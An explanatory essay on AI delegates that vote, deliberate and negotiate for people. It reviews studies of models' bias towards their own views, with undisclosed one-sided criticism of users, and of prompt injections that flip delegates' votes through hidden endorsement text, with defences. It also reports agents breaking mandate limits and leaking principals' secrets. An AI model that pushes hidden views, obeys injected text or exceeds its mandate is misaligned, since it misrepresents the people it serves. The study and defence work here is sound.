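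The order of options matters most when a delegate chooses from a long list. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) had 180 simulated voters divide a budget among 24 city projects in Zurich. When the list was reversed, LLaMA-2's collective ranking bore almost no resemblance to the original. Reversal affected GPT-4 less, but swapping the projects' ID numbers moved some of its least popular projects up the ranking. Both models are now very old. The more lasting lesson is that each vote came with a convincing reason, and the problem showed up only when the researchers added the votes together.

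Endorsements have large effects on newer models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to rate two technical policies, one on customs paperwork and one on reporting cyber incidents, and changed only which power supposedly supported them. GPT-5's average score was 80.5 out of 100 with American support and 63.2 with Russian support. Gemini's fell from 85.0 to 36.2. DeepSeek's scores hardly varied by supporter until Chupilkin asked it to justify them, and then its score for Russian-backed policies dropped from 81.0 to 47.8. Each combination had only ten runs, and a country's involvement can be a fair reason to doubt a data-sharing scheme, but the prompts didn't ask the models to take that into account. The nurse's mandate requires a one-sentence reason for some votes, so her delegate needs testing both with and without that request.

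*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) runs each comparison twice, swapping the labels and keeping everything else the same. This design is useful when a delegate chooses between two proposals with different backers.

Arguments presented alongside a measure can have a similar effect. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) gave language models mostly favourable speeches on 47 proposals. When it replaced these with speeches that took the opposite side, one Llama model supported 32 proposals instead of 43, while two Qwen models didn't change their votes.

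### Views the model disfavours

Trustee votes tend to drift towards the model's default, and a mirroring delegate's votes can too if it has little record of the person's views. The nurse already has the default on each measure, because one of her baselines is the same model told nothing about her. Fulay and colleagues asked whether the model would support the proposal and whether the proposal would benefit society as a whole. But one wording isn't enough. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, and the models' positions stayed the same across all prompting methods in only 118 of 216 cases.

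She can then divide her held-out votes by whether she agrees with the default. In the earlier worked test, her delegate was right on 78 of 100 votes. Suppose she agrees with the default on 70 of those measures, and the delegate gets 66 of them right. It then gets only 12 of the other 30 right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The delegate voted with the default 84 times, compared with her 70. She could not detect this from the overall score, which would also be 78% if the mistakes fell evenly on both groups.

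One possible innocent explanation is that her disagreements with the default are exceptions to her general outlook, which are hard for any delegate to predict. To check, she can write a second record that takes the opposite position on each issue with equal detail and conviction, and have the delegate vote from both. If it follows a record in favour of rent control 19 times out of 20 and a record against it only 12 times, the model is favouring one side.

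Asking the delegate to argue each side isn't a sufficient test. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, made six current models pick a side on 220 contested questions, then gave them other tasks on the same questions. When told to argue for a particular side, all six did so at nearly full strength, whichever side they had picked. But when a user asked for help thinking a question through and mentioned which way they leaned, replies criticised that leaning one-sidedly 46% of the time if it conflicted with the model's pick, and 16% of the time if it matched. Of all the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% didn't disclose that the model had its own view.

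The models differed most on public policy. Three largely went along with the user, Grok 4.6 pushed its own position, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer usually reached no verdict. All six pushed their views more than four times as hard on moral questions, which also appear on ballots.

Pradhan and colleagues did not have the models vote on anyone's behalf, so we can't use these figures to predict how often a delegate would cast the wrong vote. They are more relevant to rule 4 of the nurse's mandate, which requires the delegate to point out her factual mistakes. A delegate could vote faithfully from her record and still claim to find more mistakes in the views its model is biased against. She should therefore count how often it challenges her when her view matches the default and when it doesn't.

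Even plain advocacy can be slightly uneven. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 11 models on 14 topics and found that they hedged more on the con side than on the pro side in all 16 languages it tested.

### Hall's two agents

The tests described so far did not include attempts to mislead the delegate. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall reversed the vote of his personal delegate, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, on the Microsoft proposal. He used hidden text that made false claims about which investors and advisers supported the proposal. Hall notes that advanced models often, but not always, recognise such text as an attack.

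Hall's other agent imitated the proxy adviser ISS. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions based on ISS's principles, such as accountable boards and executive pay that depends on performance. Hall gave it 35 real shareholder proposals, and with the right prompt, its recommendations matched ISS's on over 90% of them.

That means at least 32 of the 35, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 78% to 97%. Hall reports the result for a well-chosen prompt and gives no score on fresh proposals, so the reported rate is probably somewhat too high. Small changes to the instructions, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed the agreement rate. So whoever writes the instructions for such a system has a good deal of influence over its votes, even if the model is neutral.

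The ISS instructions made the model much harder to persuade than it was without them, when a variety of reframings swayed it. But Hall still reversed its vote on a proposal that Disney report on its diversity programmes. The model had opposed the proposal, as ISS did, on the grounds that it strayed into running the company. It switched after Hall added a visible section that called the subject a priority for large investors, though Hall admits that such a section would look odd in a real proposal.

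Both reversals relied on claims about who supported the proposal, and neither changed what the company would have to do. Testing the agents with different endorsements beforehand might have revealed the weakness. Hall doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the experiments show that these attacks were possible but not how often they would work. Both models have successors, which may resist these attacks better.

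### One hostile contribution to a group

A delegate that takes part in a deliberation also reads what the other participants write, and any of them could try to manipulate it. Gudiño-Rosero and three co-authors studied a closely related case, in which a language model writes a statement of a group's consensus. They used data from the British experiment in 2023, where groups of about five people wrote opinions on questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. They replaced one person's opinion with a prompt injection, text meant to override the model's instructions, and checked whether the statement changed between agreeing, disagreeing and being ambiguous. They tested seven small models and used only cases where the model had reported the majority's view correctly before the attack.

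Attacks succeeded most often when a group's opinions were evenly balanced, because no clear majority constrained the model's answer. Attacks in favour of a policy turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements into agreement, compared with 58% of statements that had originally disagreed. Attacks against a policy turned 49.2% of ambiguous statements into disagreement, compared with 35.3% of those that had originally agreed. A personal delegate is probably also most vulnerable when its principal's record is evenly balanced, so those cases deserve the most testing.

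Attacks phrased as orders, or as claims that the group could never agree, worked better than emotional appeals, false authorities and made-up statistics. In nearly all the models, attacks that suited right-wing unionist parties worked more often than attacks that suited left-wing parties favouring independence. The same effort would therefore give some causes more influence than others.

The researchers then added defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how often the stance still came out wrong:

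| Defences | Wrong stance |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A separate reasoning model detects and deletes attacks | 47.7% |
| Also, each opinion becomes a label and a few bullet points | 41.6% |
| Also, training to count the opinions before writing | 20.2% |

The last step used reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing out each person's stance, finding the majority, and only then drafting the statement. An untrained model given a calculator for the count still got 29.6% wrong.

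The detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions, yet it lowered the error rate by only about ten points. With almost every attack deleted, most of the remaining errors must have come from the model's poor counting. Part of the later improvement therefore came from better counting, not from greater resistance to manipulation. The defences also changed the stance of about 15% of statements when there was no attack.

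### Writing for the models that read for everyone

Campaigns have long tested slogans on focus groups. If most voters rely on the same few models, a campaign can privately test thousands of drafts on those models and keep the one that wins the most votes. Hall imagines the drafters of a Californian housing measure doing this in 2028, when 40% of voters use some form of AI help. If all of those voters had delegates, and the best draft switched one delegate in twenty from no to yes, the measure's yes vote would rise by two percentage points. That could decide a close vote without changing what the measure does.

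People who write proposals for company ballots already benefit from pleasing one influential proxy adviser. Hall cites research suggesting that a recommendation from the adviser ISS might move votes by 20 percentage points. If three AI systems replaced ISS and Glass Lewis, proposal writers would have three systems to study, which Hall calls an "algorithmic oligopoly". Recording each person's preferences would help, because delegates with different instructions should respond differently to the same text, but it would help less if the weakness were in a model that all the delegates shared.

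Text outside the ballot can also influence a model. *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026) describes a case from Japan in which models steered left-of-centre users towards the Communist Party. The party's newspaper archive was open to AI systems, while those of major news outlets were closed. Removing endorsements from the ballot text would not prevent this kind of influence. Comparing votes with the model default might reveal it, but only if the nurse's own views differ from that default.

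### Defences and their limits

Hall mainly recommends making the delegate concentrate on what a proposal requires and discount claims about who supports it. One way is to have a separate model reduce each proposal to a plain list of who must do what, by when and at what cost, and show the delegate only that list. This resembles the bullet points in the thesis and has the same weaknesses. The summarising model reads the original text, so an attack can target that model instead, and it may drop a detail that the principal cares about. The list would also leave out support from a patients' group she trusts, unless her record includes an instruction to keep it.

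Training can help the delegate itself resist manipulation. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training a small model to base its decisions on evidence its principal has authorised, whatever outsiders insert. Detectors can remove known kinds of attack, but Gudiño-Rosero points out that attackers can study any published detector and write text that gets past it. The near-perfect detection rate in the thesis was measured on a limited set of attacks, none designed to evade that detector.

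The nurse could also run delegates on several different models and vote only when they agree. An author would then have to mislead all of the models at once. However, models can share a weakness, as three of Chupilkin's four models did from the start.

Hall also suggests that AI companies warn users when a small change in wording reverses a recommendation. The nurse's delegate could do this for every new measure, not just the held-out ones, by voting on all six versions before it casts the real vote. The extra votes cost little. They won't catch an attack that survives the rewriting, and they will send her more questions, mostly about close calls. Her mandate doesn't cover this yet, so she could add a rule:

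> 7. Before you vote, try the measure in other words and without its endorsements. If your vote changes, show me the versions that changed it and ask me.

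## Preparing the delegate to rank, argue and bargain

So far the nurse's delegate has voted on one measure at a time, which mostly requires knowing what she supports and opposes. In some assemblies, it may also have to rank packages of measures, argue for her view, or decide whether to trade a vote on one measure for help with another.

Suppose she wants hospitals to publish their staffing levels and opposes a plan to merge two school districts. The delegate can infer from these positions that she would most like publication without the merger and least like the merger without publication, but not whether she would rather have both measures or neither. Agents that rank draft statements, such as those on Habermolt, face the same question whenever each draft gives a person part of what they want.

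The Stanford class reached a similar view after watching its agents negotiate. According to *Training AI to Govern for Us*, an agent also needs to know what its principal would fight for, what they would trade away to win something more important, and which lines they would not cross.

### When selling a vote helps

Imagine that the nurse's delegate sits in an assembly whose rules let delegates buy and sell votes for tokens. (Paying for votes is a crime in most public elections.) She has given staffing 50 of her 100 points and the school merger 10. If *w*ᵢ is the number of points she gave issue *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the probability that it goes her way, the delegate can value her prospects as

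*U* = Σ *w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ

She now has a 40% chance of winning on staffing and a 60% chance of stopping the merger. One delegate offers 30 tokens for her vote on the merger, and another will switch to her side on staffing for 30 tokens. If her delegate makes both deals, her chance of winning on staffing rises to 55% and her chance of stopping the merger falls to 40%.

| Points for staffing and the merger | No deals | Sell the merger vote, buy a staffing vote |
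|---|---|---|
| 50 and 10 | 50 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.60 = 26 | 50 × 0.55 + 10 × 0.40 = 31.5 |
| 30 and 30 | 30 × 0.40 + 30 × 0.60 = 30 | 30 × 0.55 + 30 × 0.40 = 28.5 |

Given her real points, the delegate should accept the deal and sell. A delegate that had only her positions would have to treat the two issues as equally important, and it would turn the deal down.

The points don't need to be exact. The deal gains 15 percentage points on staffing and loses 20 on the merger, so it helps her as long as she cares over a third more about staffing. The probabilities are harder to get right. If the staffing measure already has a safe majority, the tokens don't change the result, and she has given up her merger vote for nothing.

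The formula also counts only results. The nurse may hate the idea of voting for a merger she thinks will harm children, even when her vote won't decide it. She may also object to a trade that benefits both delegates but leaves everyone else worse off. She therefore has to say which votes she is willing to trade at all.

### Red lines

Red lines mark the votes that the delegate may never trade away, and they matter most for issues with few points. For example, the nurse might have given patients' right to refuse treatment only 2 points because it rarely comes up, and a delegate guided by points alone would trade that vote away first.

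A limit can also apply to the terms of a deal. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested agents that negotiated refunds, bills and private sales for simulated people. Each person's mandate let the agent accept good offers on its own, required it to ask before accepting middling ones, and barred it from accepting any offer below a set value. In 30% of the situations, the person tightened the limit partway through.

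Liu tested 17 models with downloadable weights and counted a negotiation as faithful if the agent reached the right outcome without breaking the limits, exceeding its authority or revealing secrets. The best model managed this 75% of the time and the worst 6%. The models broke at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached. A simple rule-based program was faithful in 92% of the scenarios, although Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios worked. The models were fairly small and ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest current models would probably do better. Even so, an agent may still break a limit written in its prompt.

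The nurse's mandate has a problem of its own. Selling her merger vote would break rule 1, which requires the delegate to vote as she would. If she wants her delegate to bargain, she has to add an exception:

> 8. Despite rule 1, you may trade my vote on schools and other local matters if the trade makes me more likely to win on an issue I gave at least twice as many points.
> 9. Never trade my vote on hospitals or on patients' rights.
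> 10. When negotiating the size of a school bond, accept anything up to $20 million. Ask me about amounts up to $30 million, and never agree to more.
> 11. Do not tell anyone my points or my limits.

### Speaking for someone without copying them

In a deliberation, the delegate contributes arguments as well as a vote. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) argues that requiring the delegate to say what its principal would have said is both too strong and too weak a standard.

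Let *x* be everything that has happened in the discussion so far, and *u* something a participant might say next. The real person says *u* with probability π\*(*u* | *x*), and the delegate says it with probability π̃(*u* | *x*). A perfect copy satisfies

π̃(*u* | *x*) = π\*(*u* | *x*) for every *u* and *x*

This is too strong because some differences in wording have no effect. One participant in the study wrote, with several grammatical mistakes, that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country. The trained delegate made the same point in two tidy sentences. If the process responds only to the worry about emigration, both versions will have the same effect.

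The standard is too weak because a discussion has several stages. A delegate can be nearly right at each one, and its small errors can still build up into a different result. (A perfect copy would avoid this, but nobody can build one.)

Jarrett and colleagues therefore compare where the process ends up. Their measure of how far a set of delegates departs from the real people is

gap(π\*, π̃) = max over τ and *Q* of ℒ( E[*Q*(ω) | π\*, τ], E[*Q*(ω) | π̃, τ] )

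Here τ is the process, such as a mediator that drafts statements, and ω is the final outcome. *Q* gives the value of that outcome to each participant, and E is the average over many runs. ℒ measures the difference between the average when the people take part themselves and the average when their delegates do. The formula takes the largest such difference across all the processes and ways of valuing outcomes under consideration. The delegates are faithful if this largest difference is zero.

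Every perfect copy passes this test, and so does a delegate that changes only what the process ignores. A delegate also passes easily when its principal has no influence. If a mediator discards unusual opinions, a principal with an unusual opinion gets the same result whatever her delegate says, so the gap is zero. She would want to know whether the delegate argued her case well, but the gap doesn't measure that when the mediator ignores her opinion.

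The experiment used records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to introduce a wealth tax. A language model drafted a consensus statement, everyone wrote a critique, and the model revised the statement.

Jarrett and colleagues trained two models, one thirty times larger than the other, to write a person's critique of a draft statement. The input was the draft, the person's opinion on the question, and what the person had written about other questions. Those past writings were much more useful than age, party and other demographic facts. The researchers then took 330 discussions among 462 people who were not in the training data, replaced either one person's critique or the whole group's with AI versions, and had the mediator revise the draft again.

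The predicted approval of the final statement fell significantly with critiques from untrained models, but little or not at all with critiques from the trained models. A separate language model judged how closely the new statements matched the originals. When only one critique changed, even the weakest delegate came within 13 percentage points of the best possible score, apparently because the mediator tended to ignore outlying critiques. Changing all the critiques was a more informative test, because that gap grew to 30 points and the larger trained model did notably better than the others.

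The participants never saw the new statements. A small language model estimated how much each of them would agree, so the result depends on how accurately that model predicts their views, which is much the same problem as building the delegate. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge this and say that future work needs people's own verdicts. The participants had also written the opinions that came before the critiques themselves, so each delegate started with a statement of its person's view on the question. The task would be harder if the delegate had to write the opinion too. All the models are several generations old, and the researchers intended them for simulating discussions, not for taking people's places in real ones.

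### Thirty agents in a legislature

The Stanford students let their agents bargain in a chamber voting on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent started with 100 tokens and could make public statements and offer tokens for votes. At every turn, it saw the full history, the current tally, the offers it had received and its remaining tokens.

Once an agent accepted a deal, the software cast the agreed vote, whatever the agent wrote afterwards. The students could read their own agent's private reasoning on a screen, but they couldn't redirect the agent or veto anything.

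One agent did roughly what the worked example recommends. It sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two. The student said this matched his preferences better than any other part of the session. He had never told the agent to trade by importance, and *Training AI to Govern for Us* says this may have been a fluke. An agent that sold one of the three votes at random would pick the least important one a third of the time.

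Another agent voted against its student on every proposal and gave no clear reason. It had failed to make any deals, so a binding promise can't explain its votes. The student watched the log live but couldn't work out what had gone wrong.

This failure may have had little to do with bargaining. The agents had matched their students on only 62% of votes in the earlier test. If each agent had a 38% chance of getting any proposal wrong, about 5% would get all three wrong, or one or two agents in a class of thirty. To measure the chamber's effect, the class would need to have every agent vote alone on the three proposals first. This would also help explain why the agent switched sides on its student's most important issue, since a change between the two votes would suggest pressure from other agents.

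The most common odd behaviour was paying agents that already agreed. Suppose a proposal has 14 yes votes and 16 no votes. Paying two opponents to switch wins the vote 16 to 14, but paying two supporters leaves the count unchanged. Paying a supporter can make sense, because a binding deal stops anyone else from buying that vote, but the class saw no sign that the agents were planning this. The tokens were also worth nothing outside the game, so the agents had little reason to spend them carefully.

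In a separate experiment, Hall gave a group of Claude agents a shared pool of tokens and encouraged them to write their own constitution. After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and the agents had spent nearly all their debating time on procedure. A principal would struggle to supervise a delegate in an assembly like that, even if the delegate followed her instructions.

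A more controlled study suggests that the weakness in dealmaking goes beyond one class. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had private weights for the terms and a point at which it should walk away. They scored each deal from 0 at that point to 1 at the agent's ideal outcome.

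In one condition, only the seller's agent was told what the buyer cared about most. Its written reasoning showed that it understood this information, but the agent used it to please the buyer. The buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. Final prices depended much more on the first price mentioned than on the agents' weights. Requiring each agent to write down before every offer what it would give and what it wanted in return did not make the deals more efficient.

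These were older models, and current ones may bargain better. In any case, the delegate can judge a trade by using an ordinary program to do the arithmetic in the table above, while the language model supplies the estimates and conducts the conversation.

### Losing without noticing

Principals whose agents bargain better than others get better results. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 of the company's employees each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then their agents traded with one another on Slack without checking back with them. In the version where people exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

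Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Haiku sold one broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

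People rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

This is reasonable evidence that many people missed the difference, but it doesn't show that nobody noticed. The preferences leaned in the right direction, and 28 people are too few to detect a modest effect. An average fairness score near 4 can also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025) likewise found large differences between models in the deals they got for their users, along with overspending and unreasonable agreements.

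Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in Anthropic's market, so the nurse can't make up for a weak model by asking it to be tough. She also can't rely on feeling satisfied to judge how well it bargained. She could have two models negotiate the same practice issues from her record and compare the results using her points.

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had guessed his taste correctly, but a second one was presumably worth much less to him than the first. The ten-minute interview had recorded what people wanted but left little time to find out what they already had.

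Bargaining agents can also make everyone better off. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. In each game they could use one kind of AI help: an advisor that suggested offers, a coach that commented on theirs, or a delegate that traded for them. The group's total gains rose significantly only when the delegate was available. People with the advisor or coach often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions, which were better for the group than their own offers. The delegates' offers also raised gains by about 22% for players who weren't using a delegate. Yet 44% of participants liked the advisor best, and only 19% the delegate.

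The game assigned every player an exact value for each colour of chip, so nobody had to find out how strongly anyone felt. A delegate in a real assembly has to estimate those values, and the accuracy of its estimates limits how well it can bargain.

### What to tell the delegate

A principal who knows that her delegate will meet others may wonder how much to tell it, and whether to tell it the truth. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse the first question with a mathematical model of two people. Each person's delegate starts from the model default and moves towards the person's real view as it learns more:

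expressed view = λ × real view + (1 − λ) × default

The weight λ ranges from 0 (the person reveals nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything). The group's decision is the average of the two expressed views. Each person wants a decision close to their own view, but explaining that view takes effort, and the last details take the most.

Suppose the question is how much to spend, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the default is 5. With the cost of effort that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, −ln(1 − λ), the results are:

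| What the two people want | Weight λ for each | What the delegates say | Decision | Decision if both spoke in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 0.67 | 7 and 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.89 | 7.67 and 2.33 | 5 | 5 |

When two people agree, each leaves some of the explaining to the other, and both end up with less than they wanted. They explain more when they disagree, because each has to counter the other's influence. In the model, nobody ever reveals everything, and the person whose view is further from the default always reveals at least as much as the other. Someone close to the default can do better through a delegate than in person, because the other person's delegate understates that person's view.

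The model assumes that both people know the default and each other's views. Real voters seldom do, and no one has tested the model on them. But it still makes sense for the nurse to spend the most time on issues where she disagrees with the default, even if she expects plenty of allies. An assembly could also require everyone to complete a minimum interview, so that people who agree don't all leave the work to one another.

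In that model, people can hold back but can't lie. If they could lie, someone who wanted 8 but whose delegate was going to say 7 could correct this by exaggerating. At a weight of 0.67, claiming to want 9.5 would make the delegate say 8.

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, works out when such a lie pays. Let θ be what the principal really wants and π(θ) what the delegate does after an honest report. *U* is how well an action serves her, and *m* can be any action that some report, true or false, would get from the delegate. The most she can gain by lying is

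*W*(θ) = max over *m* of *U*(*m* | θ) − *U*(π(θ) | θ)

She can steer the delegate only through her report, so lying can get her at most the best action within the delegate's range. If the delegate already takes that action when she is honest, *W* is zero and she has no reason to lie.

Dube's main example is an agent that bids at auction exactly what its principal says an item is worth. Suppose the item is worth $100 to her, and the only rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. If the winner pays the loser's bid, she should tell the agent the truth. If the winner pays their own bid, telling the truth earns her nothing, because she always pays $100. If she tells the agent $50 instead, she wins half the time and makes $50 when she wins, for an average of $25. The same agent therefore serves her well only under the first rule. A delegate that opened every negotiation with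 its principal's real limit would give her the same reason to lie to it about that limit.

Another reason to hold something back is that the delegate may leak it. In *Loyal Agents*, GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. In tests of small models, training cut leakage in single replies by 31 to 44 percentage points. The models Liu tested revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the rule-based program's messages, the program's average gain fell from 70% of the best available to zero. However, Liu designed the simulated opponent to exploit any such leak, and opponents that run on language models often fail to do so.

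Exaggerating her views to counter the default is still a poor solution for the nurse, because her record will then misdescribe her and the delegate may refuse trades she would have welcomed. The right amount of exaggeration would also change whenever the developer updated the model. Exaggeration is more useful as a test. She can give a copy of the delegate a more extreme version of her record and compare how well the two versions predict her held-out votes. If the extreme record predicts them better, the delegate is shifting her views towards some other position, and that needs fixing.

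The person can store her limits in a separate program that reports only whether an offer is acceptable, so the negotiating model can't leak them because it doesn't have access to them. An opponent might still find a limit by making slightly different offers until the program accepts one, so the program should also restrict how many offers it will check.

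## Supervising, correcting and verifying the delegate in use

The nurse's mandate already lists some cases in which her delegate has to ask before it votes, such as hospital measures and contradictions in her record. Most measures fall outside that list, and the delegate will be surer of her view on some than on others. Asking her about every small doubt would save her little effort over voting herself, but a delegate that never asked would cast some wrong votes, and she might not find out.

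### When to ask

Let *p* be the probability that the delegate's vote is the one the nurse would cast, *C* the cost to her of a wrong vote, and *A* the cost of asking her. Voting without asking costs her (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, and asking costs *A*. Escalation, which means handing the decision back to her, is therefore worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *C* > *A*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *A*/*C*

Minutes are a convenient unit for comparing the harm of a wrong vote with the burden of a question. Suppose she would give up 20 minutes to prevent a wrong vote on a library tax, and a question takes her 3 minutes to read and answer. The delegate should then vote alone when its confidence is above 1 − 3/20 = 85%, and ask her when it is below that.

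The 20 minutes measure how much she minds a vote against her views, whether or not it changes the result. If she minded only the votes that changed the result, hardly any question would be worth three minutes.

| Cost of a wrong vote | The delegate asks when its confidence is below |
|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 95% |
| 20 minutes | 85% |
| 10 minutes | 70% |
| 6 minutes or less | It never asks |

(The last row follows because a delegate choosing between yes and no is always at least 50% confident in the likelier answer.)

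The rule assumes that the nurse's own answer is always right. If she misreads 6% of questions, the expected loss from asking is 3 + 0.06 × 20 = 4.2 minutes, and the threshold falls from 85% to 79%. Each question also becomes more of a burden as the number of questions grows. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* reports Buterin's observation that people who have to decide something every week take part eagerly for the first month and then lose interest. The tenth question of the week should therefore count for more than three minutes.

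The confidence figure also has to be calibrated. Fulay and colleagues suggest either reading off the probability the model gives to the word "yes" or asking the model for a number, but neither method guarantees calibration. Suppose the delegate reports 90% confidence on a group of measures and is right on only 75% of them. If it votes on all of them without asking the nurse, she loses an average of 5 minutes per measure to its mistakes, when asking her would have taken 3. An underconfident delegate wastes her time with questions it didn't need to ask.

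She can correct this overconfidence by replacing the delegate's claimed confidence with its accuracy on her held-out votes. A claimed 90% then becomes 75%, and the delegate asks her before voting. But if the delegate claimed 90% confidence on only 30 of those votes, the 75% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Her later answers won't narrow that margin much, because the delegate asks only when it is unsure, so they don't show how accurate it is on the votes it casts alone.

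A delegate's confidence doesn't protect it against manipulation, since hidden text in a measure can make it both wrong and certain. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026) describes a setup that uses fixed limits. A small program stands between the model and Buterin's messages. The model can read them and write to Buterin himself, but it can't write to anyone else until he confirms. He thinks it reasonable to let a model spend up to $100 a day from a cryptocurrency wallet without asking.

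A similar program could check the votes of the nurse's delegate before they are cast, submitting those on local matters and holding the rest until she confirms them. It should take each measure's category from a list she ticks at the start of the season. If the delegate chose the category, an attacker could target that choice.

Buterin wants risky actions to require approval from both the person and the model, hoping they fail in different ways. If each independently misses one bad vote in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if the nurse reads only the delegate's summary and agrees with whatever it recommends, she will miss every bad vote it misses, so both will miss one in ten.

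### A public trial: Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where agents deliberate on behalf of people who aren't there. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built it, and by May 2026 it had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. *Habermolt* describes how it works:

1. **Interview.** The agent chats with its user, one question at a time, and saves what it thinks worth keeping in a free-text document called its memory.
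2. **Autonomous participation.** On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed as a consensus. It may also propose its own. (A user can instead send the agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent then interviews them about that topic first.)
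3. **Choosing a statement.** A voting rule called the Schulze method compares every pair of statements across all the rankings and picks a winner.
4. **Review.** A weekly email shows the user one thing the agent did. A language model selects it by comparing each unreviewed action with the agent's memory and estimating the risk of misrepresentation. The user can edit the opinion, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it, and the platform recalculates the result.

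At the end of each scheduled run, the agent is instructed to save anything new about its user's values. Unless the user has sent a correction, the agent has learned nothing new about them, so it could save its own guess as a fact. Also, when someone proposes a statement late, the platform puts it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agent that made the ranking looks again. The paper counts only one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which suggests that agents seldom went back.

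The winning statements were popular and vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a consensus in ten deliberations, using two language models as judges rather than asking the participants. The live system's statements represented the participants better than a single model's summary did in 62% of clear-cut comparisons according to one judge, and 93% according to the other. They scored 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on, while a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The paper concludes that participants' agents wouldn't recognise that specific statement as their own, but the judges disagreed about this, with one preferring it to the ordinary summary 26% of the time and the other 87%.

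### What similar opinions can show

Low and colleagues couldn't measure directly whether the agents' opinions were faithful, so they measured how alike they were. A program turns each opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Cosine similarity* then compares the directions of two lists, and is 1 when they point the same way. These are the averages for opinions in the same deliberation:

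| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of the agents that wrote these opinions had what the paper calls a substantial memory, but the threshold for that was 200 characters, or about two sentences.

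Agents with longer memories didn't give more distinctive opinions. Memory length had a correlation of +0.15 with how similar an agent's opinion was to the others, so longer memories went with very slightly more similar opinions, possibly because people who write long profiles resemble one another.

Low and colleagues suspect that the models expressed their own views instead of the users'. This is plausible and fits the drift towards the model default in other experiments, but similarity between delegates' answers is weak evidence for it. If ten nurses all want hospitals to publish staffing levels for the same reason, ten faithful delegates will write nearly the same thing. Diverse answers wouldn't show that delegates were faithful either, because delegates that picked positions at random would also give diverse answers.

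The comparison between the rows is more informative than any single figure, though it has problems too. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and they came from users who had chosen to spend time on a particular question. Such people may hold more distinctive views, and some questions produce more varied answers than others. The platform's instructions also require every opinion to open with a clear claim, follow it with the strongest reason and avoid hedging, which makes texts look alike whatever their users believe. (Agents running elsewhere could use other instructions and were just as similar, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

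A fairer test would have the same people take part both ways in the same deliberation. Each person would then see four opinions, one written for them from memory and three written for other people, and pick the one closest to their own view. If people picked the opinion written for them little more than a quarter of the time, the memory would be adding almost nothing specific to them.

### Why mistakes stay in place

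Of the 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. For now, a supervisor can't treat the other 83 people's silence as approval, because many of them may never have looked at what their agent submitted. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, write that people don't bother to check an agent when the deliberation won't change anything. More might check if their money or rent depended on the outcome.

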